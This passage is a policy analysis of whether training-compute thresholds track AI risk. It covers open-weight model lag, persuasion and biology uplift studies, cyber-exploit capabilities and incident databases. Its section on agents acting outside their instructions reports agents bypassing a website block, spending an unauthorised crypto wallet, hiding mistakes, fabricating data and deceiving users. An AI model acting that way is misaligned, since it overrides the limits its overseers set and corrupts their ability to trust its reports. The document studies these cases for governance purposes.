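| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 3.3×10^25 | 142 | DeepSeek-R1 update, May 2025 | 4.0×10^24 | 142 | 3 months |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | 147 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 | 148 | 7 months |

In the first pair, training compute fell by a factor of 6.4 in 21 months, or about 2.8 a year. That matches the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, and DeepSeek-V3 was also the better model. In the second pair, training compute fell eightfold in three months. In the third, xAI trained Grok with five times the compute of the American threshold, and seven months later a model trained with well below the European threshold had the same ability. Better algorithms alone, at 2.8 a year, would have taken more than four years to reduce compute that much.

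Much of the difference in the third pair probably comes from the larger model, Grok 4. Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative. Grok 4 may also have used far more compute than it needed, since GPT-5, with an estimated 6.6×10^25 FLOP, scored 150 a month later. But even if the estimate for Grok 4 is five times too high, Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with about a seventeenth of the compute. The formula's two-year wait therefore looks like a slow case.

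Epoch AI's data contain no compute estimates for some newer open-weight models, including GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, which may have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier is therefore only a rough guide to when a capability becomes available below a threshold, though it is a good guide to when its developer loses control of it.

### The lag of open-weight models

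Epoch AI measured the lag between open-weight and closed models for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted the closed model as not clearly better if the open-weight model beat it in at least 5 per cent of the resamples.

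Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, or six if they had to score higher outright. The lag had averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent figure, based on a different index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, while the newest Claude model scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the parameters on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

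These figures may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do so more aggressively. *How far behind are open models* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Closed developers also keep some of their best models to themselves, so the frontier is further ahead than public scores show.

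In its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier in spring 2026. Brand and Lambert (2026) noted in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, that CAISI's results showed the gap widening. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier, with overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

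AISI measures hacking ability in two ways. The first is 70 short tasks, graded from beginner to expert, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best models released four months before it. The second is a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. In 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months.

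AISI warned in July that open-weight models might not match the unusually large jumps that two closed models had made in the spring. By the end of the year, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi's parameters five months after Mythos 5 came out. Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3.

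| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best on each day | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | 8 months |
| CAISI, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
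| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | 5 months |

The evaluators used different tests and different definitions of catching up, so the table can't show whether the lag is shrinking. But every estimate in it is between three and eight months, much less than the roughly two years it would take for better algorithms to cut the necessary compute tenfold.

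### Models that run on a home computer

Many of the best open-weight models are too large for a personal computer, so Epoch AI has also measured the lag for models that fit on a single gaming graphics card. The largest card it considered, Nvidia's RTX 5090, costs under $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI calculated that this card can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters, compressed to roughly half a byte each, and still have room for the conversation and the operating software.

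Epoch AI then drew one trend line through the scores of the best models that fit on such cards and another through the scores of the best models of any size. On average, the first line trailed the second by 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of a well-known general knowledge test) and 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index. On LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the gap was 12.4 months. For example, a model from the South Korean company LG with 32 billion parameters scored 74 per cent on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, seven months after o1 scored 75.

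The data end in August 2025, and small models may be more closely tuned to the tests than large ones. Long reasoning also limits model size, because a model that writes 20,000 tokens before answering needs about 15 gigabytes to keep them in memory, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. Still, a lag of 6 to 12 months is much shorter than the couple of years Toner estimates it takes before a high-end gaming chip can do a task that once needed a world-class cluster.

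Models of this size are almost certainly below the American thresholds. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 40 billion parameters would need 42 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times what DeepSeek used for V3. It would need about 420 trillion to reach 10^26.

### The "meek models" argument

Gundlach and colleagues go further and argue that the leaders' advantage will eventually shrink even if they keep spending far more than everyone else. Their "meek" models are those with a small, fixed budget. The argument starts from a scaling law that links training compute, C, to a language model's prediction error, or loss:

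loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

An error of 1.7 remains however much compute is used, because human text is partly unpredictable. Ten times as much compute cuts the error above 1.7 by only 30 per cent, so each further tenfold increase lowers the error by less than the one before.

They then compare a developer that always spends $1,000 with a leader that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, which together multiply the value of a budget by 3.9 a year. Their equations give the following gap:

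| Years since both spent $1,000 | Leader's spending | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after just over three years and then narrows, even though the leader is by then spending hundreds of thousands of times as much. With an older scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window", in which regulators can focus on a few developers and trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models. They argue that after this window closes, restricting compute alone may not keep frontier abilities from becoming common.

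The gap closes faster for people who run models than for people who train them. Gundlach and colleagues assume that someone with a fixed budget can run a model nine times as large each year, until they can run the best model available. They find some support in commercial prices, since the best models costing between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens have moved much closer to the best models overall on MMLU-Pro. Their evidence on training is weaker. When they compared models with similar numbers of parameters, the gap seemed constant or even growing, and they call the data inconclusive.

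The argument assumes that every developer has the same algorithms, that spending, hardware and algorithms keep growing at a steady rate, and that all models learn the same thing, the prediction of human text. The first assumption conflicts with Pilz and colleagues' observation that the leading developers now keep their algorithms secret. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning and AI-written data break the third, because a model that learns from its own attempts has no fixed body of text to converge on. They add that in competitive games, a player whose compute keeps growing might keep extending its lead.

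### When a short lag is still a large gap

A small difference in loss, or a lag of a few months, can mean a large difference in what a model can do. Suppose one model completes each step of a task correctly 95 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent. The two are hard to tell apart on a single step, but the first completes a 20-step task 36 per cent of the time and the second only 12 per cent.

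Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts the lag into a difference in task length. It uses measurements by the evaluation group METR of how long a task a model can complete half the time, counted as the time a person would need. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind and that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. When the best closed model could manage tasks of about 12 hours, the open-weight one could manage about 7. If both kept the same pace, open-weight models could handle 46 hours by the time closed models could handle 80 (two working weeks). The difference would have grown from 5 hours to 34, although the lag would still be 4.4 months.

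Danger may also jump at a particular point instead of rising smoothly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. The company gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 had similar ability about five months later, with safeguards that were easy to bypass. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the lag they report is consistent with the government evaluators' figures.

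For those five months, having the ability or not mattered far more than a few points on an index. This supports the frontier account, because very few people then had the most dangerous models, and duties on the developers could cover those models. It also shows that such duties gain little time. AISI found that the lag in hacking ability stayed roughly constant through 2026 while openly available models became better at hacking, so a model downloaded in December is more dangerous than one downloaded in January, though both are about equally far behind the frontier.

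## What smaller models can do in harmful uses

Scores on general tests are a poor guide to how much harm someone could do with a smaller model, and researchers have compared models of different sizes on only a few harmful tasks. Size makes little difference to how persuasive a model is, and very small models can already make convincing fake faces and voices. Frontier models have held large leads in building software attacks, each lasting a few months. In biology, the main trials have tested only the strongest models available at the time, so the effect of size is unknown.

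A training-compute threshold covers a harm better when the harm rises steeply with compute, because models just below the threshold are then much less dangerous than models above it. When the harm rises gradually, any threshold leaves out models that are nearly as harmful as the ones it covers.

### The computing that harmful campaigns need

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the American think tank RAND, estimated how much computing power one person would need to run disinformation campaigns, email fraud, sexual extortion and voice-cloning scams. The estimates assume the person uses only openly available models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

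The estimates start from past cases, such as automated accounts that posted between 50,000 and 100,000 messages about Brexit, and an email fraud that cost a company millions of dollars. Puri broke each case into the posts, emails, images and recordings it would require, then generated samples of each on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, and measured the computation they took. Puri varied uncertain details, such as the length of a post or the sharpness of an image, at random over many simulated runs to get a range of estimates for each campaign.

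Ten V100 chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign. Many campaigns would fit on one such chip or on a powerful Apple desktop computer.

These figures measure the compute for running models, which training thresholds don't count. The models would also fall below those thresholds. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 2.7×10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the EU's upper threshold.

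Lowering compute limits enough to stop the harmful campaigns would also stop some legitimate users. Puri measured five ordinary workloads in the same way as the campaigns: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls, detecting spam and training a recommendation system. Each took more compute than any of the campaigns. The compute for a single biomedical experiment could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. Five workloads are too few to show what share of legitimate users a lower limit would affect.

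Puri was thinking mainly of limits on access to chips, such as export controls. Lowering training-compute thresholds would have a similar problem. By Epoch AI's counts from mid-2025, lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP would have covered about six times as many models. The new duties would fall on the developers of those models, and people running scams would still download them.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that models this small are good enough, which Puri concedes nobody has fully proved. But the evidence is fairly strong for images and sound. In one experiment that Puri cites, people recognised fake faces only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model that made the faces had fewer than a billion parameters. Listeners did about as well with synthetic voices, some of them from models with fewer than 10 million parameters.

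The evidence for text is less direct. Claude 3.5 wrote deceptive emails as persuasive as those of human experts, and several open-weight models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it in a public ranking where users vote for the better answer. A higher place in that ranking doesn't guarantee that a model writes better scam emails. Puri also accepts that compute limits can restrain harms that grow with computation, such as mass surveillance or drone swarms.

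### Persuasion rises slowly with scale

The best measurements of how a potentially harmful ability changes with model size come from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 76,977 British adults each rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with an AI model that was trying to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

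The models ranged from about 7×10^21 to an estimated 5×10^26 FLOP, so they spanned the thresholds in both Europe and the United States.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, of the same size | 3.5 |
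| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, a developer would need about 29 times the compute to match the gain from the reply-choosing method, and about 160 times to match the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. Telling the model to use facts required no extra training compute and raised its average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

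Size may matter even less among commercial models. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open-weight models of different sizes the same later training, each tenfold increase in compute moved opinions by a further 1.8 points. Among models that developers had refined with their own methods, the increase was only 0.3 points, and the data were consistent with no gain. A later version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), which are estimated to have used about 5 and 12 times as much training compute, respectively.

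Llama 3.1 8B, which fits on a laptop, took about 7.5×10^23 FLOP to train, a thirteenth of the EU's upper threshold. The reply-choosing method raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the earlier GPT-4o, which took roughly 50 times as much compute to train.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with few computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. Their experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the small model relied on a large one. At each turn, the small model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to persuade. Someone without access to a large model would need a smaller one to pick the replies, and the experiment did not include one. Without any model picking replies, the small model still had about two thirds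 of the effect.

Persuasion by AI does more damage when the claims are false, and size is an unreliable guide to accuracy too. Larger models made more accurate claims when they had the same post-training. But in one experiment, more than 30 per cent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one but less accurate.

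A follow-up experiment helps explain why model size matters so little. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several frontier models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. After coaching, the debaters still lost by 4.1 points. When the researchers also limited the AI to messages of about 51 words, sent after about a minute and a half, its advantage disappeared.

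The AI normally wrote almost 300 words per reply within a second and made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. A small model can also write long replies quickly, so it probably shares much of this advantage, but the follow-up didn't test any small models.

The opinion shift among people who talked with an AI also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points 5 to 10 months later. Hackenburg and colleagues note that reaching more people may therefore matter more than persuading each one better. If one model shifts opinions by 9 points and another by 12, the weaker one can produce the same total shift with a third more conversations. A campaign's reach depends on money, accounts and the rules of online platforms, and very little on the model's training compute.

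### Biology: trials without small models

A persuasive message can do some harm even if it is mediocre, but making a biological weapon involves a long series of steps, and a mistake at any of them can end the attempt. A model's help with such a weapon might therefore be worthless up to some level of ability and very dangerous beyond it. Researchers look for this effect with "uplift" trials, which compare people who use AI with people who have only the internet.

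Uplift is large on written tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult questions and computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to mid-2025 frontier models were about four times as accurate as those without. The novices with access also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

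AI gave novices little advantage in laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. One group had frontier models without the usual safety filters, and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

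With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Benchmark results at the time looked very different. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

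One explanation is that laboratory work requires practical skill that nobody can learn from text, in which case better models would help only slowly. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another obstacle when they reread the participants' notebooks and conversations. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12 finished the task. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

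Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a method that could work, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29) instead of 21 per cent (12 of 56). Models had often given wrong advice on a problem that required no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might show more uplift.

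That would make newer models more dangerous, but it wouldn't show that size was the cause, because models released a year apart differ in training methods as well as compute. Since Kimi K2.5 has matched a leading model of July 2025 on general ability, the kind of help given in the laboratory trial is probably already available below the EU's upper threshold. The trial can't show how much more a novice would gain from the best models of late 2026.

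The newest models still seem to be pulling ahead in the capabilities that matter for risk. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many test questions no longer distinguish one model from another, and that recent models have gained mainly on the difficult tasks the researchers think are most relevant to real risks. This favours the frontier account, although a higher score on a difficult test does not establish success in a laboratory.

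Developers sometimes run their own trials before they release a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's model Beam with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Novices used one or the other to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, without doing any laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. But the trial covered a single virus and had few participants, one of whom scored very differently from the rest. It could have missed a real effect, so it offers only weak reassurance.

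Specialised biological tools take far less compute to train than general-purpose models, so training compute could be a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Many are openly available, but some developers withhold details of theirs, partly to prevent misuse. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test, built with the research group SecureBio, of whether AI agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. An agent that succeeded would use a large model's ability to produce a small, specialised model, and a threshold might then cover the agent's developer but not the tool.

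### Software attacks: spotting a flaw and using it

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a dangerous ability that appeared first at the frontier. Open-weight models took about five months to match it. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that an AISI audit and Anthropic's own tests both found that the model could build working attacks on its own.

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE, a company that sells an automated security system, challenged the idea that Mythos was far ahead. AISLE's researchers isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave it to small, cheap open-weight models. All eight models spotted a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. Another small model worked out the main steps of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD,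 a related system.

AISLE also reported that small open-weight models outperformed most frontier models on a basic security reasoning task, and that no model was best at everything. So at this level, training compute doesn't predict which model will do well.

Critics objected that isolating the code made the task much easier. An attacker normally has to search a very large program without knowing where a flaw is, or whether there is one. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* adds that the small models received hints about what to look for, and that only one of them found the OpenBSD flaw.

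False alarms are a more serious problem. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, pointed out that the models reported a flaw in all 18 tests where there was one, but also in 12 of the 18 where there was none. Suppose one in every 1,000 sections of a program contains a serious flaw. At the rates in those tests, a model that read 1,000 sections would report about 667 flaws, only one of them real. Someone would have to check them all, by hand or with software.

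In *Needles and haystacks*, the security company Semgrep made the test harder by giving each model a whole file with a simple request to find the vulnerability, and repeating this eight times. The models included three leading closed ones, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two that Semgrep classed as open-source, from DeepSeek and Alibaba. None gave a fully correct account of the OpenBSD flaw. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus came closest, picking out the right part of the code every time but naming it as the main problem only once.

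So the larger public models also failed this test, which weakens the simple claim that size determines the outcome. Semgrep adds that a cheap model can be worth using even if it needs ten attempts, as long as each attempt costs a tenth as much.

Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. The essay on Mythos compares finding a flaw to noticing that a lock has a weak design, and building an exploit, the program that takes advantage of the flaw, to making a lockpick. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026), the security company Vidoc Security tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on publicly known flaws that Mythos had found. It concluded that public models already provided the main building blocks, but that using them reliably was still difficult.

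AISLE defends itself mainly by citing its record. Stanislav Fort of AISLE replied to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* that, judging by public evidence, the company's system matches and sometimes surpasses Mythos at finding unknown flaws. AISLE says the system has found 15 such flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, since mid-2025. If Fort is right, good software and expert knowledge can make up for some of a model's weakness. The record doesn't show how small a model can be and still achieve this, or whether an attacker without AISLE's expertise could do the same.

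Anthropic benefits if Mythos looks unique, and security companies benefit if their products look competitive with it. The government tests are more independent, but they use simulated networks and compare models released months apart, without isolating the effect of training compute.

### Which harms rise steeply with training compute

The experiments support a rough ordering, from harms that hardly depend on training compute to those that may depend on it heavily.

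| Harm | Rise with training compute | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake faces and cloned voices | Very slight | People are little better than chance at spotting output from tiny models | Few comparisons between sizes |
| Scam messages in bulk | Probably slight | Older models match human experts | No direct comparison of sizes |
| Political persuasion | Gentle, 1.6 points per tenfold increase | 76,977 participants, models from 7×10^21 to 5×10^26 FLOP | Paid volunteers, and effects that fade |
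| Spotting flaws in selected code | Irregular | Small models recognised publicised flaws | A few cases, hints and many false alarms |
| Carrying out a software attack unaided | Steep when the ability is new | Mythos, and AISI's tests of successive models | Training compute of leading models is secret |
| Help with biological weapons | Unknown | Large gains on written tests, little in one laboratory trial | Trials used only frontier models |

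Predictive systems such as rent-setting software don't belong on this scale, because their harm depends on the data and the people using them.

The ordering roughly matches the division between the everyday harms of widespread use and the catastrophes that legislators had in mind. A threshold does little against fake images, scams and persuasion wherever legislators set it, because models far below it are already good enough for these uses. Deployment rules or better defences would have to address these harms. A threshold can help more against software attacks, but only during the months before smaller models catch up.

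Even for software attacks, the evidence links a model's danger more clearly to how new it is than to its training compute. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models are below the American thresholds, so a developer with excellent methods could stay below them and still be the first to build a model with a dangerous ability.

The largest gap in the evidence is in biology, and researchers could fill part of it by copying the 2025 persuasion experiment. They would give models of several sizes the same later training, assign them to novices at random and compare the results, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous viruses. If 5 per cent of people succeeded with a small model and 10 per cent with a large one, researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The eight-week laboratory trial of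 2025 had fewer than 80 in each.

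## Which AI systems are involved in reported harm

Public records contain thousands of cases of AI harm, but none of the main databases records training compute, and nobody appears to have published a count that separates frontier from non-frontier systems. Fraud and other deliberate misuse make up the largest share of cases, and the reports often don't name the tool. Many of the cases in which a user was harmed involve leading chatbots. Other cases involve driverless cars, facial recognition and pricing software, which no compute threshold would cover.

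### Where the records come from

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a non-profit project, collects reports of harm or near harm from AI so that people can learn from them, as they do from aviation accidents. Contributors submit mostly news articles, and editors group those about the same event into one numbered entry. The entry numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that 123 named contributors had supplied 84 per cent of all submissions, so the database depends heavily on what a small group of people reads.

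The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and picks out events involving AI. Language models then sort these into incidents, which caused harm; hazards, which could plausibly cause harm; and unrelated events. About 1,000 AI events a day yield around ten incidents or hazards. The OECD total had reached about 19,565 by early December 2026. An article that appears more than four days after an event will probably count as a new event, so a crash and the lawsuit that follows can become two entries.

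In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues removed much of this double counting. They merged the two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, treated later lawsuits as part of the original event, and dropped OECD reports in which AI had caused no harm. That left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Language models did most of the sorting, and their labels agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 100 incidents.

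The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 AIID entries by cause, type of risk and severity, and adds no cases of its own, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* These labels are uncertain. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified the same ten incidents. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was only 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act. Four of the eight language models tested did worse than chance on the EU risk level, although clearer instructions later brought the best model up to the experts' standard.

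### Counts by type of harm

Allmendinger and colleagues classed 3,828 of their 9,001 incidents, or 43 per cent, as malicious use, such as scams and disinformation, and another 13 per cent as failures of the AI system itself. Among the 1,901 incidents they could match to a company's filings with the US financial regulator, malicious use made up 8 per cent and system failures 30 per cent, because many of the malicious-use cases have no named AI provider or deployer.

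Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) breaks down by type the 148 entries that the AIID added between May and July 2026. The last column is a rough judgement based on the entries' titles.

| Group | New entries | Systems involved | Would a compute threshold cover them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | Voice and video cloning, rarely named | Usually unknown |
| Political influence | 25 | Mostly image and video generators | Usually unknown |
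| Errors in court filings, journalism and policy papers | 19 | Chatbots and legal assistants | Some |
| Robots, driverless cars and other physical systems | 18 | Specialised systems | No |
| Sexual deepfakes | 12 | Image generators, sometimes Grok | Usually unknown |
| Other privacy and identity harms | 12 | Image and voice generators | Usually unknown |
| Chatbot harm involving self-harm, delusion or violence | 11 | ChatGPT in at least eight | Probably some |
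| Agents and cyberattacks | 11 | Mixed | Some |
| Public-sector decisions and civil rights | 8 | Mostly facial recognition and other specialised systems | Mostly no |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | Pricing and hiring software | Mostly no |

Just over half of the entries are in the four groups marked "usually unknown", where someone typically used a generator to fake a person or an event. The experiments on fake faces and cloned voices suggest that small models would often have been enough to make the fakes, but they cannot show which models the scammers chose. Most entries in three other groups involve specialised systems, and those groups together hold about a fifth of all entries.

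This breakdown has no separate group for discrimination. Allmendinger and colleagues placed 203 of the 1,901 matched incidents in a related category, representational harm, which covers discriminatory or toxic content that affects whole social groups. Of these, 141 date from before 2024, about 18 a year, and 62 from 2024 on, about 23 a year. The category leaves out discrimination that costs people money, such as a biased hiring tool, so it misses much of the harm predictive systems do.

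### Agents acting outside their instructions

Developers' disclosures include cases that journalists would be unlikely to find. OpenAI began publishing such cases after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that the six cases OpenAI released in September all arose during training or evaluation. The models had concealed mistakes, made up data or acted without permission.

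*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. The earliest was from January, and most were from May or June. Four were new that week, and OpenAI rated two of them critical. In one of the critical cases, an agent bypassed a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. A second model graded the work and marked some of the resulting answers correct.

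In another case, on 26 June, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this in September. All four newly published cases took place in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September.

These reports are unusually detailed because OpenAI keeps its agents' logs, including their written reasoning. But they come from a single company that decides what to publish, and the late discoveries suggest that other cases may remain unnoticed. There is also no published count of agent runs to compare with the 19 cases, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out how often such behaviour occurs.

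METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, drawn from several developers, in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests, took 24 from public documents and received 2 anonymously from companies. In 25 of the cases, the agent both exceeded its task and used some deception. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, though METR cannot rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or did not disclose.

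Anthropic's published reports on its models supplied 21 of the 24 public cases. This share reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how often its models misbehave. A small developer that publishes nothing has no recorded cases, and neither does someone who runs an open-weight agent at home. Lists like METR's would therefore make the problem look confined to the frontier even if it weren't.

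Some of the best-documented misbehaviour by frontier agents may also come from models below the 10^26-operation threshold that California, New York and Illinois use to define frontier models. The 21 Anthropic cases involve three Claude models from 2026, and Anthropic trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer operations than that.

### Why nobody can split the record by compute

The AI Incident Database (AIID) classifies its entries under several schemes. The fields in its *List of taxonomies* cover matters such as the sector, the AI's goal, the technology and the technical failure, but none gives the model's size.

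*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) comes closest to splitting incidents by type of system. It compares a well-known list of security weaknesses in language models with a large collection of incidents. It set aside 2,394 incidents, more than a third of the total, because they did not describe a weakness in a language model. These included false matches by facial recognition, discriminatory hiring tools and recommendation systems that radicalise people. The share is a poor estimate for AI harm in general because much of the collection comes from databases of software flaws. The remaining incidents also mix the largest language models with the smallest.

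Company names give only limited evidence of which models were involved. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the US regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. But both companies offer models of many sizes, and Alphabet's incidents include changes to search rankings. The study's main count also leaves out companies that supplied a general-purpose model for someone else's product, though including them did not change the results on disclosure.

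Even a careful report may not identify the model involved. In October 2026, AI agents that a testing company was evaluating tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch AI's website. The company described the agents as publicly available frontier models. Epoch AI did not name the models or their developers because it had not verified which were involved.

To separate frontier from non-frontier harm, investigators would need to record:

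- the exact model and version, including any model inside another company's product;
- whether its training compute exceeded each legal threshold, and whether it was at the frontier on the day of the incident;
- how far the model contributed to the harm, and whether a smaller one would have done the job;
- how many people came to harm, and how badly.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar case for agents. It recommends standard contents for incident reports and lists the information that developers and deployers should keep for investigators.

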